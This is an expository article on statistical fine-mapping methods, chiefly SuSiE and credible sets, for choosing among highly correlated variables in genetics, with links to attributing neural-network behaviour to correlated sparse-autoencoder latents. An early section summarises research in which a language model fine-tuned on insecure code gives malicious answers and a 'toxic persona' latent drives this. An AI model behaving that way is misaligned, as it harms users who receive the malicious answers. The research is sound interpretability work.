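# Choosing among nearly identical features: fine-mapping methods and the attribution of neural network behaviour

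## The problem of nearly identical variables

Variable selection is the statistical task of deciding which of many measured quantities influence an outcome. It is hard when some of those quantities are nearly identical, because data that support one of them support the others almost as well. Geneticists face this problem in fine-mapping, where they search a stretch of DNA for the variant that affects a trait. One tool for this is SuSiE, the "sum of single effects" model, which Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*. It produces a short list of variants, at least one of which probably affects the trait. Researchers who study the internal features of neural networks face a similar choice when those features are correlated, and whether fine-mapping could help them is an open question.

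### A behaviour with many candidate causes

A language model that is trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They split the model's internal state into 2.1 million components and measured how much each one's activity rose after training on the bad examples. They took the 1,000 components that rose most, amplified each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most strongly produced bad behaviour. Turning down those ten in the models trained on bad examples reduced the bad behaviour.

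The ten components resemble one another far more than randomly chosen components do, but they are not equivalent. The most powerful, which the team named the "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters, while several others are active on sarcasm. Amplifying the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, whereas amplifying a sarcasm component could cause factual errors. No single component reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the badly trained models. Choosing the component that had increased most would have missed the toxic persona, because nine others had increased more, and none of those nine made the final ten.

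Describing such a case exactly takes a few terms. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, one list for each word fragment at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. Every layer computes new activations from earlier ones, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next fragment. To make the activations easier to interpret, researchers train a second and much simpler model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each list h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

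h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

After training, the directions d stay fixed while the weights z change with the input, and most of the weights are zero for any given input. Each learned component is called a latent, with activation zⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ. "Feature" is a broader term for any direction or unit inside a network that a researcher treats as a variable. Latents are now easy to obtain. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

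Two latents can count as copies because their decoder directions are close, because they are active on the same inputs, or because they have the same effect on the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that these criteria can give different answers. The second matters most for a regression on latent activations, whose only predictors are the columns of z.

A researcher can record a latent's natural activations, which are its values while the network processes ordinary text, or can intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the network's activations. The OpenAI team amplified its candidates this way, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found candidates first and then steered them, using openly available models. Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero or to a reference value, such as its average.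 Using the gradient takes less computation. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation, so one backward pass through the network is enough to estimate the effect of any small edit.

Recording and intervening can point to different latents. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned the continuation "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An importance score designed for correlated inputs had picked out 39 latents for tasks of this type. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient had predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows that such a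 mismatch can happen but not how often.

### Why neighbouring variants go together

Geneticists have dealt with nearly identical variables for longer, and they understand well how theirs arise. A variant is a position in the genome where people differ. For a common variant, each person carries zero, one or two copies of the rarer version, so the variant enters a statistical analysis as a column of these counts, with one entry per person. Columns for neighbouring variants tend to look alike because parents pass on DNA in long pieces. Bush and Moore (2012), in *Chapter 11: Genome-Wide Association Studies*, describe how recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, cuts these pieces shorter with every generation. Two variants close together may go many generations without a cut between them, and until they are separated, people who have one usually have the other.

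The resulting correlation between variants is called linkage disequilibrium. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, and geneticists usually report its square, r². Linkage disequilibrium covers shorter stretches of the chromosome in populations of African descent, where more recombination has accumulated. But it can be extreme in any population, and typical fine-mapping studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99 or equal to 1.

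This redundancy means that a study need not measure every variant. Between 500,000 and one million well-chosen variants capture more than 80% of the common variation in populations of European descent. But a variant associated with a disease may only be correlated with an unmeasured causal variant nearby, and Bush and Moore warn against assuming that the associated variant is the cause. Measuring every variant does not solve this problem, because the causal variant is then one of many nearly identical variants in the data. According to the review *From GWAS Signals to Causal Genes in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a typical associated region holds dozens to hundreds of correlated variants, of which only a small subset is causal.

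Someone who only wants to predict a trait can pick any of the copies. For example, Dasgupta and Staerk (2026), in *Prescreen, Then Subsample*, use variable selection to reduce genetic data before training a predictor, and judge the results by predictive accuracy and computing time. But prediction suffers when the correlations between variants change. Genetic scores built on European samples predict far less well in other populations, and *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* attributes part of the loss to differences in linkage disequilibrium. A variant that is strongly correlated with the causal variant in one population may not be in another.

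Developing a treatment can depend on knowing which variant is functional. In the 2000s, association studies linked variants at the gene *BCL11A* to levels of fetal haemoglobin, a form of the blood protein that eases sickle cell disease. *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* recounts that researchers still had to work out what the gene does and find a precise target before they could develop a therapy. They found that *BCL11A* represses fetal haemoglobin, and that the functional variants lie in a stretch of DNA that controls the gene's activity in red-blood-cell precursors. The gene-editing treatment Casgevy cuts that stretch, which suppresses *BCL11A* and restores fetal haemoglobin, as *Molecular and therapeutic frontiers in anemia therapy* explains. Editing an inert neighbouring variant, however well correlated, would not have helped patients. Someone who wants to remove an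 unwanted behaviour from a neural network by ablating a feature has the same reason to identify the feature that causes it.

### Four variables and two effects

Fine-mapping usually starts from linear regression, which models an outcome y as a weighted sum of variables plus random noise:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + e

Each x is a column of measurements, one per person or per prompt. Each b is a coefficient, the change in y that goes with a one-unit change in its x while the other variables stay fixed. An effect variable is one whose true coefficient is not zero. In most applications of interest here, nearly all coefficients are zero, and the task is to find the effect variables.

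The SuSiE paper by Wang and colleagues contains a toy example that isolates the difficulty. Exactly two variables have an effect, numbers 1 and 4. Variable 2 is a perfect copy of variable 1, and variable 3 is a perfect copy of variable 4, while no other variables are correlated. Since x₁ = x₂, the first two terms of the regression collapse into (b₁ + b₂)x₁. The data can determine the sum b₁ + b₂ but carry no information about how it divides, and more data of the same sort will not change that. With a large enough sample an analyst can still reach a firm conclusion:

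(b₁ ≠ 0 or b₂ ≠ 0) and (b₃ ≠ 0 or b₄ ≠ 0)

In words, the answer is "1 or 2, and 3 or 4". This is the best answer available because it states that there are two signals and leaves open which variable in each pair carries the signal. Most of the usual methods give a different answer.

The lasso, a popular method for selecting variables, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Suppose variables 1 and 2 are identical and the fit gives them a combined weight of 1. The splits (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same predictions and the same penalty, so they are equally good solutions. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that this holds for identical variables in general, as long as the split keeps the signs the same. The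 software still returns only one solution. It might select variables 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, without indicating that other combinations fit equally well.

In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Tibshirani (2012) ran two lasso algorithms on the same dataset of five observations and ten variables. One selected variables 1 to 4 and the other only 1 to 3, although all lasso solutions to a given problem make identical predictions for the observed data. Tibshirani also showed that the solution is unique with probability one when the variables come from a continuous distribution. Exact ties are therefore a special case, but they arise easily in genetics because the variables take only the values zero, one and two.

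Even when the solution is unique, two variables that correlate at 0.999 differ so little that random noise in y can determine which gets the larger coefficient. Zou and Hastie observe that the gap between two lasso coefficients need not shrink as the correlation approaches 1. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* (Kollipara, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) also describes the lasso as unstable when variables are strongly correlated.

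Zou and Hastie's remedy, the elastic net, adds a second penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. This breaks the tie in favour of the even split, because (0.5, 0.5) has a sum of squares of 0.5, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have 1. Near copies also get similar coefficients. If their correlation is ρ and the squared penalty has strength λ₂, two coefficients of the same sign can differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, in units set by the size of y. At ρ = 0.99 the bound is about 0.14/λ₂. Keeping groups together makes sense if the aim is to list all the genes in a shared biological pathway, which is one use Zou and Hastie had in mind. In the toy example, however, it means selecting all four variables, which taken literally implies four effects when there are only two.

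Adding error estimates after selection does not help much. Selective inference computes p-values that account for the selection step, but these concern the size of the coefficients within the selected model. If the lasso has picked variable 2, its coefficient can be estimated very precisely because variable 2 is a perfect copy of the real cause, and the wrong variable can then have a highly significant p-value.

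Other procedures do address the choice of variables, by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the variables they report. Here they fail in the opposite direction, reporting nothing even though the data leave no doubt that two effects exist. Reporting variable 1 alone would have about an even chance of being wrong, far above a typical limit of 5% or 10%, and the same is true of each of the other three variables.

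Ranking the variables by importance has the same problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when variables are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to the trained model, stable under retraining, and complete (meaning it has no ties) all at once. For a symmetric pair, retraining with a different random seed reverses the order up to half the time. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% showed unstable rankings. Averaging over many retrained models restores stability, but the resulting ranking has ties.

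An analyst who cannot tell single variables apart might sort them into groups first and then select groups. This would work in the toy example, where the groups are obvious, but in real data correlations fade gradually, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. Clumping, a common shortcut in genetics, keeps the variant with the strongest association in a region and discards its close correlates. Dasgupta and Staerk note that if a region holds more than one distinct signal, clumping may discard one of them.

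Bayesian methods come closest to giving the wanted answer. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of effect variables before the data are considered and normally favours combinations with few variables. They then update these probabilities according to how well each combination explains the data, and the result is the posterior. In the toy example, four pairs fit equally well, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and each receives a posterior probability of about 0.25. Every pair includes variable 1 or 2 and variable 3 or 4, so the answer can be read from the posterior.

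With hundreds of variables, however, the list of combinations is too long to read. Most software condenses it to one number per variable, the inclusion probability, which is the total posterior probability of all combinations that contain the variable. In the toy example, each of the four variables gets 0.5. These numbers are correct, but they don't show which variables are interchangeable. A different posterior, with probability 0.5 on {1, 2} and 0.5 on {3, 4}, would produce the same four values, yet it would give a probability of 0.5 that neither variable 1 nor variable 2 had any effect. Inclusion probabilities also shrink as the number of identical variables grows. If an effect is certain but could equally come from any of 50 identical variables, each has an inclusion probability of only 0.02, and a reader looking for high values would miss all of them. SuSiE avoids these problems by reporting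 sets of interchangeable variables directly, which in the toy example are {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

In a neural network, "which variable has the effect?" can mean which feature's natural activations best account for changes in the output, which is the question a regression addresses. It can also mean which feature's value the later layers use, so that changing that feature alone would change the output.

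## Selecting one variable and stating the uncertainty

The regression question is easiest to answer when exactly one variable has an effect and the only doubt is which one. Single-effect regression models this case. Wang and colleagues trace it to Servin and Stephens (2007), and geneticists used it for years before SuSiE, which sums several single-effect regressions. It is too simple for much real data, but it gives the kind of answer needed in the toy example. If only variable 1 has an effect and variable 2 is its perfect copy, then with enough data each gets a probability of about 0.5 of being the variable with the effect, and the other variables get almost none.

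### A probability for each candidate

The model is a regression with a single term:

y = b xⱼ + e

The analyst does not know j, the position of the effect variable, or b, the size of its effect, and so assigns a prior to each. The prior probability that variable j is the effect variable is πⱼ. These probabilities add up to 1 and are usually all set to 1/p, where p is the number of variables. The prior on b is normal with mean zero and variance W, which makes small effects in either direction more plausible than large ones. The noise e is also normal.

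To compare the candidates, the analyst regresses y on each variable alone, ignoring all the others. Each of these p small regressions yields a Bayes factor, BFⱼ. This is the probability of the observed outcomes if variable j has the effect, divided by their probability if no variable has one. Bayes' rule then turns the Bayes factors into posterior probabilities:

αⱼ = πⱼBFⱼ / (π₁BF₁ + π₂BF₂ + … + πₚBFₚ)

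Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025) write the formula in this form in *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model*, which extends SuSiE to data on when people develop a disease. Suppose four candidates have equal priors and Bayes factors of 5,000, 4,000, 800 and 200. The Bayes factors add up to 10,000, so the values of α are 0.50, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02.

This formula does not include correlations between the variables, which affect α only because similar columns have similar Bayes factors. Two identical columns always have the same Bayes factor, so with equal priors they have the same α. Each regression can leave out the other variables because the model allows only one effect; without that assumption, leaving them out would usually be a mistake. Fitting each variable separately also keeps the computation small, since 1,000 variables require only 1,000 regressions but have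 about 10^301 possible combinations.

The values of α add up to 1, so each measures a candidate only relative to the others. Spain and Barrett (2015), in *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits*, note that the probabilities assume that the region holds exactly one causal variant and that this variant is among those analysed. If the causal variant is missing from the data, all the probability goes to its proxies, which are variables that correlate with it but have no effect themselves. The formula also does not include the possibility that no variable has an effect. When there is no signal, the Bayes factors differ little and every α stays near its prior value.

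### From a z-score to a Bayes factor

Association studies usually report a z-score for each variant, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Wakefield (2007), in *A Bayesian Measure of the Probability of False Discovery*, derived an approximate Bayes factor that needs only z, the squared standard error V and the prior variance W. Turned upside down, so that large values favour an effect, it is

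BF = √(V/(V + W)) × exp[(z²/2) × W/(V + W)]

The exponential grows very fast with z. The square root is always below 1 and penalises a prior that covers a wide range of effect sizes, because such a prior puts little probability near the one the study found. In Wakefield's example, a study estimates a relative risk of 1.316 with a standard error of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, so z is about 2.7. With W = 0.35², the exponential is about 33 and the square root about 0.27, so the data are roughly 9 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Wakefield worked with logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, where the formula relies on a large sample. The formula is exact for linear regression with normal noise of known variance.

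Researchers still use this method. *Genetic association and machine learning improve the prediction of type 1 diabetes* (2026) applied it in one genomic region, after a stepwise search had separated the signals there. For each signal, the study computed Wakefield's Bayes factor for each variant correlated with the strongest variant, then divided each Bayes factor by their sum.

The weak point is that someone has to choose W. Wakefield warns against very large values, because they push the square root towards zero and so favour "no effect" however strong the data are. Spencer, Cox and colleagues (2015), concerned that results can be sensitive to this choice, replaced the single value of W with a probability distribution in *Novel Bayes Factors That Capture Expert Uncertainty in Prior Density Specification*.

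The danger is smaller in single-effect regression, because the variables are compared with one another rather than with "no effect". Two strongly correlated variables on the same scale have nearly the same V, so the square root cancels when one Bayes factor is divided by the other. W then affects the ratio only through the fraction W/(V + W) in the exponent, which is close to 1 as long as the prior is wide compared with the standard error. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, give the conventional choice for disease studies as W = 0.2². This means a 95% prior probability that one copy of the causal variant multiplies the odds of disease by between 0.68 and 1.48. Wang and colleagues also describe how to estimate W from the data by maximum likelihood.

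### What a credible set promises

Wang and colleagues define a credible set of level ρ as a group of variables that has a probability of at least ρ of including at least one effect variable, meaning one with a nonzero coefficient. To build a 95% set from a single-effect regression, the analyst sorts the variables by α, largest first, and adds them one at a time until their total α passes 0.95. For the four candidates above, the running totals are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98, so the set contains the first three.

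In a study of type 1 diabetes, Hutchinson and colleagues report two variants at the gene *PTPN22*, rs2476601 and rs6679677, with a squared correlation of 0.996. The first got a probability of 0.856 and the second 0.144, so the standard 95% set contains both. Hutchinson and colleagues think the first is probably the cause because it changes the protein that the gene encodes, a biological fact that the association data do not contain.

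A variable outside the set may still have an effect. Wang and colleagues compare its exclusion to a non-significant p-value, which does not establish that an effect is absent. With the 50 identical variables mentioned earlier, each with a probability of 0.02, the total passes 0.95 at the 48th. The remaining two are as likely to be the cause as any of the others, and were left out only because of how the software ordered the ties.

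Some fine-mapping methods use the same term for a set meant to contain all the effect variables. *Identifying causal variants by fine mapping across multiple studies* (2021) describes MsCAVIAR, a method that looks for the smallest set that contains every causal variant with at least a stated probability. The two definitions agree when there is exactly one effect variable but differ when there are two or more. In the toy example, the "at least one" sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The only 95% "all" set is {1, 2, 3, 4}, because leaving out any one variable lowers the probability of including both effect variables to 0.5. This larger set doesn't show how many effects there are or which variables could substitute for each other.

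Wang and colleagues have a deeper objection to the "all" definition. No finite dataset can rule out that a variable has a tiny effect, so no method can guarantee that it includes every effect variable unless it selects everything or assumes in advance that effects are few. Someone who is planning laboratory tests and worries about missing a cause may still prefer a set that aims at completeness, if it is plausible that effects are few. The sizes of the two kinds of set are not comparable. *Multi-ancestry colocalization approaches* (2026) tests four methods for finding causal variants that two traits share, but does not compare all four in regions with two causal variants, because two of the methods rely on one kind of set and two on the other.

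### How fast the evidence separates a cause from its proxy

The amount of data needed to shrink a set to the true cause depends partly on how strongly the cause correlates with its proxies. Suppose a cause x₁ and a proxy x₂ each have variance 1, their correlation is r, and regressing y on x₁ alone gives an expected coefficient of b. A one-unit rise in x₂ goes with an average rise of r units in x₁, so regressing y on x₂ alone gives an expected coefficient of rb. For a small effect the two standard errors are almost equal, so if the cause has an expected z-score of z, the proxy has one of about rz.

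The same holds in studies that compare patients with healthy people. In *The Decay of Disease Association with Declining Linkage Disequilibrium*, Maadooliat, Bansal and colleagues (2016) proved that the chi-square statistic of the proxy, which is proportional to z², equals r² times that of the cause. The result holds whether the variant is dominant, recessive or something in between. It ignores sampling noise, which they examined separately by simulation.

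Putting z and rz into Wakefield's formula, with a wide prior, gives the expected gap between the two Bayes factors on the logarithmic scale:

log BF₁ − log BF₂ ≈ (1 − r²)z²/2

With equal priors and no other serious candidates, the odds in favour of the cause equal the exponential of this gap. The table below gives the results for r = 0.99, where 1 − r² is only 0.0199. The two probability columns assume that both z-scores take their expected values, while the last column allows for sampling noise.

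| Expected z of the cause | Expected z of the proxy | Gap in log Bayes factor | α of the cause | α of the proxy | Chance that the proxy has the larger z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.95 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 36% |
| 10 | 9.90 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 20 | 19.80 | 3.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 8% |

A z-score of 5 is very strong evidence that some variable in the region has an effect, but it barely favours the cause over the proxy. Both variables stay in the 95% set until z reaches about 17, when α for the cause passes 0.95.

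*Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) gives the expected z-score of a single effect as b√n/σ, where n is the sample size and σ the standard deviation of the noise. So z² grows in proportion to n, and so does the gap between the cause and a proxy. Moving from the second row of the table to the third takes four times as many observations. If the cause explains 1% of the variance in the outcome, a proxy at r = 0.99 drops out of the 95% set at around 30,000 observations, and one at r = 0.999 at around 300,000. These figures hold only if the regression model is correct.

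Udler, Tyrer and Easton (2010), in *Evaluating the power to discriminate between highly correlated SNPs*, estimated a similar requirement for genetic studies. Telling a functional variant from its correlates typically takes a sample one to four times larger than detecting the association did. The standard threshold for detection across the genome, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, corresponds to a z-score of about 5.5. By the formula above, the sample that brings the cause to this threshold is about enough to separate a pair correlated at 0.9, but a pair at 0.99 needs a sample roughly ten times as large.

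Having more proxies increases the uncertainty, even when each proxy alone would be easy to rule out. If the cause in the last row of the table has 20 proxies instead of one, each correlated with it at 0.99, every proxy still has a Bayes factor about 54 times smaller than the cause's, but α for the cause falls from 0.98 to 0.73. The 95% set then contains 18 of the 21 variables.

For exact duplicates, 1 − r² is zero, so the gap is zero at every sample size and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The choice of π alone then determines the odds, which is awkward if, for example, a sparse autoencoder has split one feature among several latents and nobody knows how to divide the prior among them.

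When the duplicates are not exact, a well-founded prior can help as much as a great deal of data. Making one variant's prior probability ten times its neighbour's adds 2.3 to the gap between their log probabilities, about as much as the data contribute at r = 0.99 when z is 15. In a simulation by van de Bunt, Cortes and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci*, a tenfold preference for variants in the coding parts of genes raised the share of 95% sets with fewer than ten variants from 26.9% to 35.8%. However, the simulation placed every causal variant in a coding region, so the preference was certain to favour the causal variants.

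### What it costs to name a winner

Many analysts would look at α values of 0.73 and 0.27 and report the first variable. Sampling noise makes this riskier than it looks. In the model that Zou and colleagues describe, the noise in the two z-scores is itself correlated at r, so their difference has mean (1 − r)z and variance 2(1 − r). The probability that the proxy comes out ahead is then

Φ(−z√((1 − r)/2))

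where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At r = 0.99 and z = 10 this is Φ(−0.71), or about 24%. One study in four would name the wrong variable, at a level of significance that few people would think to question.

The values of α also vary with the noise. At z = 10 the gap in log Bayes factor has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so α for the cause commonly falls between 0.40 and 0.92. Despite this variation, the 95% set rarely excludes the true cause. It does so only when α for the proxy exceeds 0.95, which happens in about 0.3% of studies at z = 10 and in fewer than 1% at any other signal strength. The drawback is that at z = 10 the set contains both variables in about nine studies in ten.

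With realistic numbers of candidates, the most strongly associated variant is less often the causal one. Van de Bunt and colleagues simulated disease studies of 20,000 people, each covering one million DNA letters with a single causal variant. In the easiest setting, half of all chromosomes carried the risk version, and each copy multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5. Even with every variant measured, the most strongly associated one was the cause in only 79% of simulations. The figure was 2.4% when 5% of chromosomes carried the risk version and each copy multiplied the odds by 1.1, which is closer to the effects that real studies find.

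In the easiest setting, the median 95% credible set contained one variant. In the hardest, more than 95% of the sets contained over 500 variants. Sets that large don't help in choosing an experiment, but they fairly describe what the data could support.

Listing the selected variant with every variant whose correlation with it exceeds a fixed cut-off does not account for the strength of the evidence. Spain and Barrett explain that a larger study can distinguish more closely correlated variants, so the right width for the list depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on the correlations. Van de Bunt and colleagues tested a squared-correlation cut-off of 0.9. For causal variants with a frequency of 10% and an odds multiplier of 1.2, this rule often gave shorter lists than the credible sets did, but 24% of its lists with fewer than ten variants lacked the causal one. The credible sets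 showed no such rise in errors.

All these simulations had one causal variant per region, as the single-effect model assumes. Van de Bunt and colleagues also added a second causal variant to each region, with the same frequency of 10% and the same multiplier of 1.2, and analysed the data as if there were only one. The median 95% set grew from 15 variants to 19. In 30.5% of the regions, the set had fewer than ten variants and included at least one of the two causes, but a set that small included both in only 5.2% of the regions.

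## Adding up several single effects

SuSiE drops the assumption that only one variable has an effect, but keeps the calculation for each effect as simple as in single-effect regression.

### The model

The p coefficients of a regression form a vector, b = (b₁, b₂, …, bₚ). Wang and colleagues write this vector as a sum of L others:

b = b⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾ + … + b⁽ᴸ⁾

Each vector on the right has exactly one non-zero entry and is called a single effect. The position and size of that entry have the same priors as in single-effect regression, except that the variance W can differ between effects. When L = 1, the model is single-effect regression. In the toy example, if variable 1 has a coefficient of 1 and variable 4 has a coefficient of 0.5, the true b is (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0.5).

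Two single effects can fall on the same variable, so L is an upper bound on the number of effect variables. Such overlaps are rare when there are many more variables than effects. With ten effects and 1,000 equally likely variables, the prior probability of any overlap is about 4%. When overlaps are rare, the model is nearly the same as a standard Bayesian model in which L randomly chosen variables have an effect.

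Writing b as a sum of single effects makes computation easier. Under a standard prior, each coefficient is separately zero or nonzero, and the resulting posterior is hard to compute accurately. In SuSiE, if all but one of the single effects were known, an analyst could subtract their contributions from y and find the last one with an ordinary single-effect regression.

### Fitting one effect at a time

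Nobody reveals the other effects, so the fitting algorithm uses its current estimates of them. Wang and colleagues call it iterative Bayesian stepwise selection (IBSS). It starts with all L effects set to zero and then repeats these steps:

1. Take one effect, l, and subtract from y the expected contribution of all the other effects. What remains is the residual.
2. Fit a single-effect regression to the residual. This gives each variable a probability α of being the effect variable, and an estimate μ of its coefficient if it is.
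3. Multiply α by μ for each variable. The products are the new expected coefficients for effect l.
4. Go on to the next effect. After the last one, return to the first, and stop when a full pass changes almost nothing.

Suppose the toy example has the coefficients above, all variables have variance 1, and the sample is large. The first single-effect regression is fitted to y itself. Variables 1 and 2 have equal Bayes factors, far above those of the other variables, so each gets an α of 0.5 and a μ of about 1. The expected coefficients are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and they contribute 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ to y, which equals x₁ because x₁ = x₂. Subtracting this contribution removes the first effect completely without deciding which of the two variables is responsible.

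The second regression therefore starts from a residual with the first effect removed. It gives variables 3 and 4 an α of 0.5 each and a μ of about 0.5, so the expected coefficients are (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25). Another pass changes nothing. The two credible sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, as they should be.

Forward selection is the traditional method closest to IBSS. In the version Wang and colleagues use for comparison, it also regresses y on each variable separately, but then picks the single best variable, subtracts its fitted contribution and looks for the next one. In the toy example, it would arbitrarily pick variable 1 or 2, then variable 3 or 4, and the output would not show that either choice was arbitrary.

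When the copies are imperfect, a wrong pick can also distort later steps. If forward selection picks a proxy whose correlation with the cause is r, a fraction 1 − r² of the effect stays in the residual. At r = 0.9 this is 19%, which in a large sample may be enough for forward selection to pick the true cause later, as if it were a second effect. Forward selection never revises its first pick, while IBSS re-estimates every effect on every pass.

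The extra work is modest. One pass takes time proportional to the number of observations times the number of variables times L. Wang and colleagues fitted ten effects to a simulated dataset of 1,000 observations and 50,000 variables in 43 seconds. Zou and colleagues showed that IBSS can use the sample size and the sums of squares and products of the data columns instead of the individual observations, with the same results if these summaries are exact. Yang and colleagues use the same loop in their extension to survival data.

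### Why duplicates stay together

IBSS resembles a rule of thumb, but Wang and colleagues proved that it is a way of approximating the posterior. The exact posterior over all L effects is too complicated to compute, so the algorithm looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions, an approach known as variational inference. In this family the L effects are independent of one another:

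q(b⁽¹⁾, …, b⁽ᴸ⁾) = q₁(b⁽¹⁾) × q₂(b⁽²⁾) × … × q_L(b⁽ᴸ⁾)

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are the same. The divergence from an unknown posterior is hard to calculate directly, but it satisfies

log p(y) = F(q) + KL(q, posterior)

where p(y) is the probability of the data under the model. The left side does not depend on q, so any change that raises F lowers the divergence by the same amount. F is called the evidence lower bound, and it can be calculated. Wang and colleagues proved that, if all the other factors stay fixed, the choice of q_l that maximises F is exactly the posterior from a single-effect regression on the residual. Every step of IBSS therefore raises F or leaves it unchanged. Under mild conditions the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change to q would improve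 F to first order. This need not be the highest point.

Variational methods for variable selection before SuSiE treated the variables as independent of one another, which works badly for duplicates. In the toy example, the data show that variable 1 or variable 2 has an effect. An approximation that gives each an independent probability of 0.5 also gives a probability of 0.25 to neither having an effect, which the data rule out. The KL divergence penalises this heavily, so an approximation of this kind fits better when it puts nearly all the probability on one of the two variables. The resulting near certainty about variable 1, for example, comes from the approximation and not from the data.

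Carbonetto and Stephens (2012), in *Scalable Variational Inference for Bayesian Variable Selection in Regression*, tested such a method on simulated genetic studies. Under realistic conditions, it often gave wrong inclusion probabilities for individual variables, but its estimates of overall quantities, such as the settings of the prior, were remarkably accurate. Ray and Szabó (2019) showed that the usual algorithm for fitting these approximations can also be highly sensitive to the order in which it updates the variables.

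SuSiE assumes independence between single effects instead of between variables. Each factor q_l is a joint distribution over all p variables, under which exactly one of them has a non-zero coefficient. It can therefore represent "exactly one of variables 1 and 2 has an effect" without loss.

Wang and colleagues also proved that IBSS gives two identical columns identical posteriors if their prior probabilities are equal. This holds after every step, even if the algorithm stops before converging, because each step is an exact single-effect regression. The elastic net has a similar property only at its exact optimum, and Wang and colleagues note that standard software can return substantially different coefficients for identical variables. Methods that sample randomly from the posterior may treat duplicates equally only in the limit of a very long run.

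Treating the effects as independent can also produce wrong probabilities. It causes no error in the toy example, because two independent fifty-fifty choices give each of the four pairs its correct posterior of 0.25. But suppose that x₁ + x₂ is almost equal to x₃ + x₄, and that the data support {1, 2} and {3, 4} with a probability of 0.5 each. Then the position of one effect determines the position of the other, which no pair of independent choices can reproduce. The best approximation puts nearly all the probability on one of the two pairs. If this is {1, 2}, the method reports two credible sets, {1} and {2}, each with a probability near 1, when the correct probability is 0.5.

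Callahan and Zhu (2026) report in *SuSiNE* that a single run of SuSiE can behave this way in genetic fine-mapping, settling on one explanation without exploring others that fit the data equally well. The guarantee for identical columns therefore covers variables that can replace one another individually, but not combinations that can replace one another only as a whole.

### From fitted effects to reported sets

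After the last pass, each of the L effects has its own list of α values, from which the analyst builds a 95% credible set exactly as in single-effect regression. The same values also give an overall inclusion probability for each variable. Because the approximation treats the effects as independent, the probability that none of them falls on variable j is a product, and

inclusion probability of j ≈ 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ) … (1 − α_Lⱼ)

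For example, a variable with an α of 0.5 in one effect and 0.1 in another has an inclusion probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

The analyst has to choose L without knowing how many effects there are. Setting L too high usually does little harm. Once the real signals are accounted for, the residual contains little but noise, so a surplus effect spreads its probability thinly over many variables. With 1,000 variables, eight surplus effects add less than 0.01 to each inclusion probability. Wang and colleagues got good results with L = 10 on simulated data with one to five effects, and 10 is now the default in their software.

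Surplus effects still produce credible sets, which can contain most of the variables in the data. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any set with a purity below 0.5, where purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two variables in the set. They chose this threshold mainly to match an earlier method and admit that any choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice rarely mattered in their simulations, because most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05.

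Purity measures only how alike the variables in a set are and does not depend on the outcome y, so a pure set can still be false, meaning that it contains no causal variable. *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, a Stephens Lab tutorial from SuSiE's developers, uses simulated data in which 23 of 5,000 variants have effects, most of them small. Standard SuSiE returned five sets, four of which were false. Raising the purity threshold to 0.8 left three sets, so at least two of those must be false. Non-causal variants had picked up signal from several causal ones at once, and some of these non-causal variants were closely correlated with each other.

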